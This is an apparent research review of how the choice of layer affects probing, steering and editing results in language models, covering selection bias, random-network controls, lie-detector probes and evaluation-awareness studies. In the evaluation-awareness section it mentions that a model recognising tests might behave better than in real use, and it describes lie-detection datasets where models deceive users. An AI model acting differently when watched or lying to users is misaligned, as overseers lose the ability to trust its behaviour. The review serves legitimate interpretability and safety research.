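The gaps in *Character Information in Language Models* were much smaller, between 0.001 and 0.019. Each is an average over 16 models, so it should be compared with the EEG study's average, not its maximum of 0.191. Several things could explain the remaining difference. Each task had about 800 examples, built from at least 405 different words. The researchers assigned words to folds at random, so a layer that did well on two folds was likely to do well on the third. In an EEG study, the selection and test data may come from different people.

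The check may slightly understate the gaps, because the scores used to choose a layer for one fold came from probes partly trained on that fold. But the researchers had decided before collecting the data that they would restate their earlier results if the average gap exceeded 0.03 and grew with the depth of the model, and neither happened.

Other language-model studies also found little inflation. *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift* (2026), which uses cross-validation to select several layers for a hallucination detector, put the bias at no more than 0.010. Sadeghi and Becker found that their AUROCs varied by at most 0.04 between layers from three-eighths of the depth upward. They chose the best direction at each layer on the same data they reported, but their results barely changed when they chose it on one held-out split and reported it on another.

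Easy tasks help keep the bias small. In *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), probes on GPT-2 Small and BERT-base scored close to 1 at every depth in an easy setting, so the choice of layer hardly mattered. In a harder setting, the best layer beat the last by 0.9 to 6.0 points. So if a language-model probe has a high score and hundreds of varied test items, choosing the best layer probably adds a point or two at most. The bias could be much larger for small test sets with many related items.

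### The dead salmon problem

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from the brain imaging study with the dead fish and repeats that study's mistake on a language model. The researchers gave random weights to BERT, an older and fairly small language model, so it had learned nothing. They ran 300 sentences from film reviews through it and averaged the activations over each sentence. For each layer, they computed the principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most. They then tested every combination of layer and component for a correlation with the sentiment of the review and, in a grid of the results, coloured each cell with a p-value below 0.05.

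The resulting grid has coloured cells, although this network cannot have learned anything about sentiment. Chance alone would colour about one cell in twenty. The paper deliberately omits any correction for the number of tests, and says these weak correlations should disappear with one.

The simplest correction for testing many layers is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For the 32 layers in the worked example, each test would use a level of 0.16%, and the best layer would need an accuracy of about 65% to be significant. Bonferroni ignores the correlation between layers, so it is stricter than necessary. It also adjusts only the significance test, so the best layer's score remains inflated.

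The paper describes this as the easy case. In the harder cases, an effect is large compared with guessing but no larger than in a random network. A random network still receives different input vectors for "wonderful" and "awful", and a probe can use the difference. The paper reports results for sentiment probes trained on 1,000 sentences at every layer of trained BERT. The probes at all layers did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from probes on 100 copies of BERT with random weights. Correcting for the number of layers would not have revealed this problem, because sentiment really is decodable from the activations. It would be a mistake to conclude from that alone that BERT learned to represent sentiment.

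### Choosing the layer on held-out data

The most direct repair for selection inflation uses different data for choosing the layer and for reporting its score:

1. Divide the data into training, selection and test sets, and keep related items, such as paraphrases or recordings of one person, in the same set.
2. Train a probe at every layer on the training set.
3. Score all the probes on the selection set and choose the best layer.
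4. Score only that layer's probe on the test set, once.

If the layer is chosen on separate validation data, errors in the test set don't influence the choice, so they still average zero at the chosen layer. *Hidden APIs in Language Models* (2026) used validation data to choose layer 19 of a Qwen model, and fixed the layer and token position before making the reported test comparisons. It also shows the whole curve of scores by layer, so readers can tell a broad plateau from a narrow, noisy peak. Scores were high from about layer 16 to layer 23. An error confined to one layer is unlikely to explain such a plateau, but the plateau is weaker evidence against an error that neighbouring layers share.

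Held-out selection removes the bias but doesn't guarantee a good or stable choice. When several layers nearly tie, tiny differences in the selection data determine which one is chosen. Jeon and colleagues ran one comparison of a trained and an untrained EEG model twice. The trained model's lead was 0.011 in one run and 0.104 in the other, because near-ties on the validation data led to different stages being selected.

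The data used to select a layer may also differ from the data researchers care about. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026), the usual validation procedure chose layers 4 and 5 of the 80-layer Llama 3.3 70B for two existing lie-detector probes. The researchers considered these layers unusually early. For their main results they used a selection procedure based on role-play, which chose layers 22 and 36, and they reported the early layers as controls. Neither choice was consistently better. For one probe, moving from layer 5 to layer 36 raised the AUROC from 0.505 to 0.956 on one measure but lowered it from 0.292 to 0.000 on another. Overriding a rule because its result looks odd adds a researcher degree of freedom, so it helps that the paper reports results for both choices.

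### Nested cross-validation

A separate selection set is expensive when data are scarce, and the result depends partly on how one random split happens to fall. Nested cross-validation repeats the whole procedure over many splits. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to test whether a probe can predict if a model's code will pass its tests before the model has written any of it. The probe reads the activations of Qwen3-4B, a 36-layer model, at the last token of a programming problem. Di Cicco had 444 problems and repeated these steps 50 times:

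1. Set aside a random 20% of the problems as the outer test set.
2. Divide the other 80% into five parts, and use ordinary cross-validation on them to choose the layer and the regularisation strength, which limits the size of the probe's weights.
3. Retrain the probe with these settings on the full 80%.
4. Score it once on the outer test set.

With eight layers, five regularisation strengths and five inner parts, this takes 10,000 training runs plus the 50 retrained probes, which is feasible only because the probes are simple. The average AUROC was 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a classifier that used only prompt length.

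The 50 splits did not agree on a layer:

| Layer | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 | 33 | 34 | 35 | 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times chosen | 13 | 16 | 4 | 3 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

This is not surprising, because in a separate sweep the cross-validated scores of all eight layers were between 0.873 and 0.878. The score of 0.881 measures the procedure of choosing one of these layers and training a probe there, not layer 30 itself, so it would not support a claim that code correctness is located at that layer.

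Nested cross-validation also can't find a layer that the researcher never tried. Di Cicco recorded only layers 29 to 36, reasoning that properties like this usually become easier to separate with depth. But the scores declined slightly after layer 30, so a better layer might well lie below 29. The published 95% interval, ±0.008, is probably too narrow as well. All 50 splits draw on the same 444 problems, so they don't show how much the score would change with new ones. They also don't show what would happen with another probe or token position, which is a question for multiverse analysis.

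### Shuffling the labels and repeating the search

A permutation test measures how high the best layer would score if there were nothing to find:

1. Run the full layer sweep and record the best score.
2. Shuffle the labels so that they no longer match the examples.
3. Repeat the sweep with the shuffled labels, retraining the probe at every layer, and record the best score again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times.

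If B is the number of shuffles, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of shuffles whose best score is at least the real one) / (B + 1)

Vicidomini (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, ran this test on Qwen2.5-1.5B with 45 pairs of sentences such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet". The test randomly swapped the labels "true" and "false" within the pairs and repeated the scan of 29 layers, 200 times in all. With the shuffled labels, the best layer's AUROC averaged 0.588 and exceeded 0.664 in 5% of shuffles. The real labels gave 0.938, which no shuffle reached, so p was 1/201, or about 0.005. The search alone can therefore produce a best-layer AUROC of 0.65 on these sentences, which might otherwise be mistaken for a weak truth signal.

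Each shuffle of the labels has to be the same at every layer. Shuffling separately for each layer would make the layers' errors independent, which would exaggerate the best score expected by chance and hide runs of false positives across adjacent layers. Rahimimovassagh and colleagues therefore kept each shuffle fixed across all 48 blocks.

The probe also has to be retrained each time, because fitting it adds some of the noise. *Excess Separability* (Braun, 2026) compared this test with one that kept the trained probe fixed and only resampled the test items. In simulations with nothing to find, the fixed-probe version gave false positives in up to 8.7% of cases, and the retrained version in no more than 2.5%.

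Retraining can take very little compute. Braun used ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large weights. Its predictions at layer l equal a matrix Π_l multiplied by the vector of labels. The matrix doesn't depend on the labels, so the researcher computes it once for each layer and data split, and each new shuffle then takes a single multiplication. Braun estimates that 1,000 shuffles of 2,000 items over 24 layers take seconds on a laptop.

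This approach is called the Westfall-Young procedure. *GLOW* (2026), a method for analysing brain images, uses it to limit the chance of any false positive across a whole image. If some locations contain a real effect, claims about particular locations also require that this effect not change the scores that locations without an effect would get by chance. The same condition applies to a researcher who wants to name particular layers as significant, rather than show only that at least one layer is.

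A small p-value shows that the labels are related to the activations, but not why. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) examined cases where the text given to a model conflicts with what the model learned in training. The best AUROC across layers 8 to 28 was 0.94 for the conflict under study and 0.98 for a matched control comparison. Both had the lowest p-value the test could produce, 0.0005, so the test could not show that the probe had specifically detected this kind of conflict.

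Braun ran into a related problem when trying to detect whether a model had seen benchmark questions in training. A probe can separate old questions from new ones by topic or style alone. In simulations where old and new questions differed only in such surface features, a test based on raw probe accuracy falsely detected contamination every time. Braun then subtracted the accuracy of a second probe trained on surface features, but the best-layer score still gave false positives between 3% and 99% of the time, depending on how many features the second probe used. Braun replaced the maximum with a test of how accuracy changed with depth.

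### Comparing with a random network

A random-initialisation control addresses the harder dead salmon cases. The researcher runs the same analysis on many networks that have the same architecture as the trained model but random weights. To account for the layer search too, the researcher compares the trained model's best layer score with the best layer score from each random network.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* made the comparison layer by layer. When the probes predicted parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers of the trained BERT scored significantly higher than the random copies. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of this information is already in the input vectors and survives a pass through random layers. The control therefore measures only how much training added to what a probe can read.

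This comparison needs more than one random network. When Jeon and colleagues drew two sets of random weights for the same EEG model and benchmark, the best-stage scores differed by 0.030 on average and by as much as 0.115. The average difference is nearly as large as their mean selection penalty.

The researcher also has to decide what to randomise. In a test on Pythia-160m, the dead salmon paper kept the trained input vectors, randomised only the transformer blocks, and predicted the latitude and longitude of places from the activations for their names. The input vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. Passing them through random blocks lowered this to about 38% at the last layer, while the trained blocks raised it slightly, which is evidence that the trained blocks learned something about geography. Randomising the input vectors as well would have made it impossible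 to separate what the blocks learned from what was already in the input.

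## Probes: findings that change with depth

Held-out data and null comparisons don't help when the layers really differ, because two researchers can each fix a layer in advance, measure it accurately and still reach opposite conclusions.

### One lie detector at two depths

In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) tested whether probes trained on some kinds of lie can detect others. They read the activations of Mistral-Small-3.1-24B at 20% and 66% of its depth. They took the first depth from Liars' Bench, an earlier benchmark for lie detectors, and the second from a study that found deception easiest to detect in the middle-to-late layers. Neither choice depended on the new test scores, so selection inflation can't explain the differences between the two depths.

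The training data included 1,000 examples from DolusChat, a collection of truthful and deceptive chat responses. The test data were four datasets from Liars' Bench. The table gives AUROCs for a logistic-regression probe and for a reference probe trained on one half of each test dataset and scored on the other half.

| Dataset | What counts as a lie | Logistic, 20% | Logistic, 66% | Reference, 20% | Reference, 66% |
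|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game | The model tries to convince a user of something false about itself, such as that it is human | 0.76 | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Gender Secret | The model denies knowing the user's gender | 0.40 | 0.56 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harm-Pressure Choice | Asked to help with something harmful, the model picks an answer that contradicts its earlier one | 0.64 | 0.31 | 0.75 | 0.82 |
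| Harm-Pressure Knowledge Report | The model denies knowing how to do something hazardous | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.94 | 0.95 |

A team that tested only on the Convincing Game would recommend the deeper layer, while one that tested only on Harm-Pressure Choice would recommend the earlier layer and report that the deeper one does worse than chance.

An AUROC of 0.31 means that in 69% of pairs made up of one lie and one honest answer, the honest answer gets the higher deception score. Reversing the sign of every score would raise the AUROC to 0.69, slightly above the 0.64 at the earlier layer, so the deeper layer separates the two groups about as well but in the opposite direction. This difference matters a great deal for a deployed lie detector, because nobody knows in advance that the scores need reversing. Folded scores, which ignore direction, would be 0.64 and 0.69 and would make depth seem hardly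 to matter.

Moustafa and colleagues suggest that deeper layers may lose the surface features that the probe relies on. That would explain a fall towards 0.5, but not one to 0.31. The reference probe also improved with depth on this dataset, which is some evidence that the information was still there, although that probe reads a different token position. Their explanation for the very low scores on the Knowledge Report dataset seems to fit better. They call it "anti-transfer", meaning that the direction learned from ordinary lies points the wrong way when the model denies hazardous knowledge. The original Liars' Bench study found a similar score of 0.12 on this dataset with another model, Llama 3.3 70B.

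*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) reports a reversal of this kind, produced with a dataset designed to separate truth from what the user expects. A prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so a true statement went against the user's expectations, and the dataset labelled it a lie. Probes trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A probe can learn any feature that correlates with lying in its training data, and that feature may correlate with honesty in other data. If such a feature is easy to read at one depth and hard to read at another, the probe's AUROC could cross 0.5 between them.

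The drop on Harm-Pressure Choice wasn't peculiar to logistic regression. Besides the logistic and reference probes, Moustafa and colleagues tested five others:

- A mass-mean probe uses the difference between the average activations for lies and for honest answers.
- Truth2D first reduces each activation to two numbers, one for truth and one for whether the sentence is negated.
- INLP repeatedly finds a useful direction, removes it and trains another probe on what is left.
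- A truncated polynomial classifier also uses products of pairs of features.
- A follow-up probe asks the model whether its last response was deceptive, fills in "No" as the answer and reads the activations there.

All six probes other than the reference probe scored lower at the deeper layer on Harm-Pressure Choice, and five of them fell from above 0.5 to below it. The six share most of their training data, so these results are not independent. On the Convincing Game, the logistic probe scored higher at the deeper layer, but the mass-mean probe fell from 0.62 to 0.44.

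An average across probes can hide which ones change with depth. The mean score of all seven probes on the Knowledge Report dataset fell from 0.30 to 0.26 with depth, and the paper describes this dataset as easier to separate at the earlier layer. The fall comes entirely from the follow-up probe, which went from 0.42 to 0.12, while the other six barely changed on average.

The best kind of lie to train on also changed with depth. Averaged over the four datasets, training on omissions gave the highest AUROC at 20% depth, and training on exaggerations gave the highest at 66%.

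The study compared two depths in one model and ran no significance tests, so its smaller differences may be noise. Two depths are also too few to show where between them the scores on Harm-Pressure Choice reversed, or whether the change was gradual.

Another study of deception probes found that layer mattered little. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B, varying the layer, the training facts, the tokens used and the pair of system prompts that told the model to be honest or deceptive. They estimated that the prompt pair accounted for 70.6% of the variation in AUROC and the layer for 2.7%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 5.8%.

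In Gemma, Natarajan and colleagues tried layers 20, 25 and 31 out of 42, all between roughly half and three-quarters of the way through the model. The share of variance attributed to layer depends on which layers are tested, and including one at 20% depth might have made it larger. The share also reflects differences between average scores, so if a layer did better on one dataset and worse on another, the two effects could cancel. The result gave them a good reason to fix the layer and concentrate on prompts, but it doesn't show that a much earlier layer would have led to the same conclusions.

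### When a task is too easy to compare layers

Layer choice can also seem unimportant because the task is too easy, as it was for the bias probes on GPT-2 Small and BERT-base in the previous section. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* explains why this happens.

The probes had to tell which of two demographic groups a sentence mentioned. In the easy setting, every sentence contained an explicit marker, such as "man" or "woman". Let s be the distance between the two groups' average activations, measured in units of the spread within each group. If both groups form bell-shaped clusters with the same spread, the best possible AUROC is

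Φ(s / √2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. A separation of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, and a separation of 4 already gives 0.998. The measured separations in six models ranged from about 8 to 40. One layer could therefore have half the separation of another and still get the same score to three decimal places.

In the harder setting, only 30% of the sentences mentioned a group, and the rest had random labels. In 49% of pairs (0.7 × 0.7), neither sentence mentions a group and the probe does no better than chance. Even if it ranks every other pair correctly, its AUROC can't exceed 1 − 0.49/2, or about 0.755. The scores at the middle layers were between 0.67 and 0.73.

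In this setting, layer 1 or 2 was best in five of the eight combinations of model and bias type. The paper attributes this to the evidence being particular words, which are easiest to read near the input. A researcher who probed only the middle layer, as the usual rule of thumb suggests, would have missed this.

With 300 sentences, the AUROC of an uninformative probe has a standard error of about 3 percentage points, so the smallest gaps between the best layer and the last layer could easily come from picking the layer with the highest score. Even the larger gaps may not mean that some layers contain more information. If the groups are very far apart at every layer, the best possible AUROC is about 0.755 throughout, and the layers would differ mainly in how easily a probe can find the right direction from a few hundred examples.

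### The "classical pipeline" in BERT

When probes score close to 1 at every layer, it is arbitrary to say that a concept "lives" at the top-scoring layer. Scores that vary clearly with depth are better evidence, but the pattern can depend on the test examples. The best-known case comes from early work on BERT.

Traditional language software worked in steps. It labelled each word's part of speech, then analysed the grammar, then worked out who did what to whom and which phrases referred to the same thing. Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019), in *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, reported that BERT's layers follow roughly this order. One of their measures starts with a probe that sees only the input vectors, then adds layers one at a time. If Δ_l is the improvement from adding layer l, the task's *expected layer* is

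Σ (l × Δ_l) / Σ Δ_l

Suppose adding layers 1, 2 and 3 improves the score by 6, 3 and 1 points. The expected layer is (1×6 + 2×3 + 3×1) / 10, or 1.5. In the 24-layer version of BERT, parts of speech came earliest, followed by phrases, grammatical dependencies, semantic roles (who did what) and coreference (which phrases refer to the same thing).

Tenney and colleagues called their work exploratory and found that semantic information was generally spread across the whole network. Individual sentences could also break the order. In one about a baseball player who "smoked Toronto", the probes first labeled Toronto as a city, and switched to the sports team only after they had identified its role in the sentence. The paper's two measures also gave different depths. For many tasks, most of the improvement came in layers 1 to 7, but a probe that could combine all the layers gave most weight to layers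 9 to 20.

Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the results but disputed the interpretation. Tasks differ in how much text the relevant words span, and for several tasks longer spans raised the expected layer. When the researchers compared examples with spans of similar length, grammatical dependencies had a lower expected layer than named entities at every length. But when all the dependency spans were long and all the entity spans were short, the order reversed. By changing the mix of span lengths, the researchers could produce 196 different orderings of seven tasks.

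Niu, Lu and Penn (2022), in *Does BERT Rediscover a Classical NLP Pipeline?*, concluded that the pipeline-like separation "lacks conclusive empirical support". Their probe also accounted for token position, training round and random seed, and they found stronger regularities than those tied to layer depth.

*Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (Acevedo, Laio and Baroni, 2026) partly supports the pipeline idea in DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters. The researchers compared sentences that shared a grammatical pattern but not a meaning, and separately compared paraphrases. On a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means that nearest neighbours match exactly, grammatical similarity was above 0.7 at every layer. Similarity of meaning was low in the early layers, high in the central ones and clearly lower again only at the last. So meaning became easier to read after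 the early layers, but grammar wasn't confined to them. Averaging tokens instead of keeping them separate lowered grammatical similarity throughout the network.

Acevedo and colleagues say their results partially confirm the pipeline. *Do Language Models Encode Knowledge of Linguistic Constraint Violations?* (2026) presents the pipeline as established background for models like BERT, while *When Models Know More Than They Say* (2026) notes that later work complicates it, including a study that found grammatical features throughout GPT-2's layers.

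### Peaks that move

Claims about depth are also weak when small changes in the data move the peak. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) studies *evaluation awareness*, a model's ability to distinguish test prompts from real use. Safety researchers worry about it because a model that recognises a test might behave better than it would otherwise.

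Manek used 203 pairs of prompts to compute a direction at every layer, the average activation for "evaluation" minus the average for "deployment". The next step was to score 400 other prompts by how far their activations pointed in that direction, and to record the layer with the highest AUROC. The relative depths of these peaks were:

| Model family | Peak depth, from smallest to largest model |
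|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5 to 32 billion parameters) | 0.33, 0.96, 0.97, 0.56, 0.02, 0.03 |
| Gemma 2 (2 to 27 billion) | 0.89, 0.98, 0.30 |
| Llama 3.2 (1 and 3 billion) | 0.38, 0.43 |

Manek concluded that the peak moves from late to early layers as Qwen and Gemma models get larger. The proposed explanation, which Manek says should be treated with caution, is that larger models represent the distinction more abstractly and make it available in earlier layers.

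The earliest peak may have a simpler cause. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen model has 48 layers, so a relative depth of 0.02 is the first layer. The probe reads the residual stream before each layer adds its update, so the peak is at h_0 in the paper's numbering, which is the token embeddings. No information has moved between tokens at that point, so the score can depend only on which tokens a prompt contains.

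*A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) tested how stable the peaks are by resampling the 400 test prompts and finding the best layer again each time. The peaks ranged over 26% of the model's layers in the median case and 83% in the most extreme. Some models had as many as 11 different best layers. The peaks moved because the curves were nearly flat at the top, so tiny changes in score could shift the maximum a long way.

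A range of 26% is much smaller than the drop from 0.97 to 0.03 in Qwen, so resampling alone may not explain the whole pattern. Noël leaves open whether the depth really shifts with size and concludes only that a single best layer is too imprecise to show it. Reporting how often each layer scores highest would be more informative. To claim that a concept is most readable around layer k, a researcher would need a peak that stays near k when the test items change, and preferably when the training prompts change too.

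### Does evaluation awareness grow with model size?

Manek's study also contradicted an earlier one on how the strength of the signal changes with model size. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from four families, ranging from 0.27 to 70 billion parameters, and reported that evaluation awareness rises with size along a power law. Manek found no steady trend in Qwen2.5, where the highest AUROC was 0.71, 0.79, 0.69 and 0.73 in order of increasing model size. In Gemma 2, it fell from 0.76 to 0.59 as the models grew.

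The disagreement concerns a score with the layer search built in. For each model, Chaudhary and colleagues plot

max over l of |AUROC_l − 0.5|

This is the best folded score minus 0.5, so it hides reversals like the one in the lie-detection study. The scores for different models can also come from very different depths.

Results by layer may also have affected which models researchers included. Chaudhary and colleagues left Qwen out of their main analysis, citing unusual awareness patterns and earlier reports that benchmark questions had leaked into its training data. In their appendix, they note that Qwen's scores didn't rise with size and that its peaks were at different depths from those of other families. They kept Gemma-3-27B, although it peaked at layer 3 and they compared it with a Qwen model that peaked at layer 2. Leaving out a family after seeing that it doesn't fit the trend makes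 the trend look more regular, though the exclusion may be justified.

Noël mainly studied the wording of the prompts used to build the direction, rather than the layer. Noël wrote six texts telling the model it was in an evaluation and six telling it that it was in real use, which gave 36 pairings. Noël wrapped each text around the same tasks, so only the wording differed. For each pairing, Noël computed the score for four Qwen2.5 models and correlated it with the logarithm of model size.

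The 36 correlations ranged from −0.99 to +0.94, with 21 positive and 15 negative. The three pairings below share the same evaluation text, which describes human supervisors monitoring a trial.

| Text for real use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation with size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| An agent partway through a user's task | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| A model answering requests from an app | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
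| A private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

With the same models, test prompts and layer rule, a researcher would report that evaluation awareness grows with model size if they used only the agent text, but that it shrinks if they used only the private chat.

Correlations based on four models can easily be extreme by chance. To check for this, Noël randomly split the test prompts in half 20 times and computed each pairing's slope on each half. The slopes from the two halves correlated at 0.78, or an estimated 0.87 for the full set, so they depended mostly on the pairing and not on which test prompts were included. Correlations of both signs also appeared in two other model families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, though most were positive.

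Noël describes the disagreement between the two published studies as a wrapper effect, meaning an effect of prompt wording. The experiment shows that wording can produce either sign, but not that it caused this disagreement. Both studies describe a set of 203 contrasting prompts that seems to come from the same earlier project, so they may well have used the same wording. They also tested different models. As Noël notes, they share only the Gemma and Llama families, in different generations, so their trends were never directly comparable.

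### How much of the score belongs to the model

Noël used *generalizability theory* to find out what the score measures. Psychologists developed this theory for measurements that depend on choices made by the person measuring. An exam mark, for example, depends on the student, the questions and the examiner. The questions and the examiner are *facets* of the measurement, and the theory provides a way to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from the students, each facet and combinations of them. In Noël's analysis, the models take the place of the students, and the facets are the prompt pairings and the test items.

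Differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance in the score. Much of the rest came from the interaction between model and pairing, meaning that different pairings ranked the models differently. The theory also gives a coefficient between 0 and 1 for how reliably a study design ranks the models:

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mp/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

V_m is the variance between models, V_mp is the variance from the interaction between model and prompt pairing, V_mi is the variance from the interaction between model and test items, and V_r is the remaining variance. The study uses k pairings and n sets of items. With one pairing and one set of items, R was 0.018. Adding test items reduces only the V_mi and V_r terms, so an unlimited number would raise R only to 0.021. An unlimited number of pairings would raise it to 0.541, because V_mp was more than 13 times as large as V_mi.

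Researchers often want a coefficient of at least 0.80. Noël estimates that this would take about nine pairings if models differ as much as the published scores suggest. With the differences measured in Qwen2.5, no number of pairings would be enough. These figures rest on only four models. In the other two families, the model's share of the variance was also small, but the estimates varied a lot, with R ranging from 0.012 to 0.263 across all three. The pairings were Noël's own, not a sample of what researchers normally write, so the share of variance due to wording applies only to this set.

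Some of the variation came from details that the published descriptions leave out. To reproduce the method, Noël had to decide:

- which layers to include when taking the maximum
- whether to drop blank tokens and the special token that starts a text
- whether to cut off long prompts
- which characters to use for line breaks

Noël ran 12 versions of the analysis, all consistent with the published description. Differences between versions accounted for 27.5% of the variance, the largest single share. That figure combines all four choices, and Noël doesn't report how much of it comes from layer choice. Line breaks alone changed the sign of one of Noël's main results at one point in the project.

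Noël separately tested one restriction on layers, which was to leave the first and last out of the maximum. An early version of the paper had recommended this because those layers behaved differently from the others. Noël had chosen the rule after seeing results that favoured it, so tested it again on new prompt pairings, with the predicted direction of the effect fixed in advance. The interval for the change in the reliability coefficient ran from −0.283 to +0.244, which is compatible with a sizeable improvement, a sizeable loss or no effect, and Noël withdrew the recommendation. The test covered only the first and last layers, so it doesn't show what would happen if researchers read every model at one relative depth.

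Taking the maximum over layers affected the scores themselves more clearly than their upward trend with model size. For each of the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues, Noël estimated what the best layer's score would be if it came only from choosing among noisy layers. In the median model, this estimate was 30% of the published score. It hardly changed as models grew, so subtracting it lowered the correlation between score and size only from 0.60 to 0.56. Inflation from choosing the best layer therefore doesn't explain the trend. Nobody has tested whether the trend in those 15 models would survive a change of prompt wording.

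A more basic mistake with layers could have affected a published trend. Two of the score files released with the earlier studies have layers and test items swapped between rows and columns, compared with the other files. Reading these two files as stored reproduces the published figure, but reordering them to match the others doesn't. The sign of the relationship with size depends on which order is right. Noël has contacted the authors and doesn't take a position on which order they intended.

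The "evaluation" test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, while the "deployment" prompts are real user requests. A classifier that only counted words separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.993. A direction can therefore score well by picking up the format of the prompts. For four Qwen models, Noël rebuilt Manek's directions after randomly swapping the labels within each pair. The rebuilt directions had best-layer scores between 70% and 116% of the published ones.

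*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that probes on six recent models had an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. In two of the Qwen models that Noël examined, directions fitted to scrambled labels averaged the equivalent of an AUROC of 0.65 to 0.72 at their best layer. The newer probes may work much better than that, but a best-layer AUROC just above 0.7 is hard to interpret without a scrambled-label score from the same procedure.

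## Steering and editing: the best layer to read may not be the best to change

Studies of fact editing and steering have found that the best layer for reading a concept is often not the best layer for changing it, although some of the published gaps between the two are less certain than they look. Researchers who want to change a model's behaviour often intervene at the layer where a probe or similar tool finds the relevant information, which assumes that the two layers are the same.

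### Causal tracing and fact editing

Model editing changes a model's weights so that it answers a particular question differently. For example, the editing method ROME can make GPT-J, which has 28 layers, say that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden by changing the weights of a single MLP. ROME's developers chose the MLP in layer 6 because a technique called *causal tracing* pointed, on average, to the early layers.

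Causal tracing compares three runs of the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in the city of":

1. Run the prompt normally and save the activations. GPT-J gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.923.
2. Add random noise to the input vectors for "The Space Needle". The probability falls to 0.001.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put the saved activation back at one site and see how much of the probability returns.

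If the three probabilities are p_clean, p_noisy and p_restored, the tracing effect is

(p_restored − p_noisy) / (p_clean − p_noisy)

An effect of 0 means restoring the site did nothing, and 1 means it fully restored the probability. In practice, researchers restore several neighbouring layers together, and the number of layers is called the *window size*. With a window of five, the result for layer 6 comes from restoring layers 4 to 8. A wider window gives a less precise location, so a claim that tracing "points to layer 6" depends partly on the window size.

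Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether tracing tells an editor which layer to edit. They took 652 facts that GPT-J already knew, traced each one with a window of five, and used ROME to edit each one at nine different layers. Their main measure of success was how far the edit raised the probability of the new, false answer, as a share of the largest possible increase:

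(p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before)

Many facts had their largest tracing effects outside layers 4 to 9, the range that ROME and a related method normally edit. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3, others in layers 16 to 20. If tracing were a good guide, an edit at layer 6 should work best for the facts that trace to layer 6. In fact the correlation between tracing effect and edit success at that layer was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variance in edit success each factor could explain:

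| Information used to predict edit success | Variance explained |
|---|---|
| Which layer ROME edited | 94.7% |
| Tracing effect at that layer | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

The 94.7% is easy to overinterpret. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except layer 28, the last one. Most of the variance therefore probably comes from the gap between layer 28 and the other eight layers, and the choice among those eight hardly affected the score. Scores so close to the maximum also leave very little variation for the tracing effect to explain.

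But the ceiling can't fully explain the result. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis with four editing methods and five editing goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. The edit layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, which left room for the tracing effect to explain more, but the tracing effect never added more than 3.2 percentage points. It added the most when the goal was to make the model give the right answer despite noise on the subject, which is almost the same task as tracing.

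They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. Tracing shows where the model carries information about a fact during a run, while an editor needs to know where changing the weights would best alter the output. Since each layer adds to a running sum, an edit at one layer may be able to override what other layers contribute. They offer this only as a hypothesis. One difficulty they point out is that swapping a transformer's layers around usually damages the model badly, so it ought to matter where information enters.

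The ROME paper had also compared tracing with editing, but it averaged over facts first. The averages can agree even if tracing a particular fact doesn't show which layer to edit. Researchers often support claims about location by editing the layer they have identified and showing that the behaviour changes. This is weak evidence if edits elsewhere work equally well, so they also need to edit layers where the tracing effect is low.

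The study covered GPT-J, the smaller GPT2-XL and short factual prompts in English, so its findings may not apply to larger models or other kinds of knowledge. Tracing seems to have been useful for choosing which token to target. It drew attention to the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token. Hase and colleagues note that this evidence, too, would be stronger if someone tested it fact by fact.

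### Is steering 26 times stronger at the right layer?

In *Read-Best Is Not Steer-Best*, Wang, Dang and colleagues (2026) compared reading and steering in three models that accept text, audio and images. They built a vector for each emotion at each layer by subtracting the average activation on neutral examples from the average on emotional ones, then removing the two directions along which all the activations vary most. While the model generated text, they added the vector, scaled to 12% of the current activation's length. A separate classifier estimated how likely the text was to express the emotion, and the steering effect was the change in that probability.

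Every condition was also run with a random vector of the same length as the emotion vector. If the random vector changes the score just as much, the emotion vector's direction contributes nothing to the effect.

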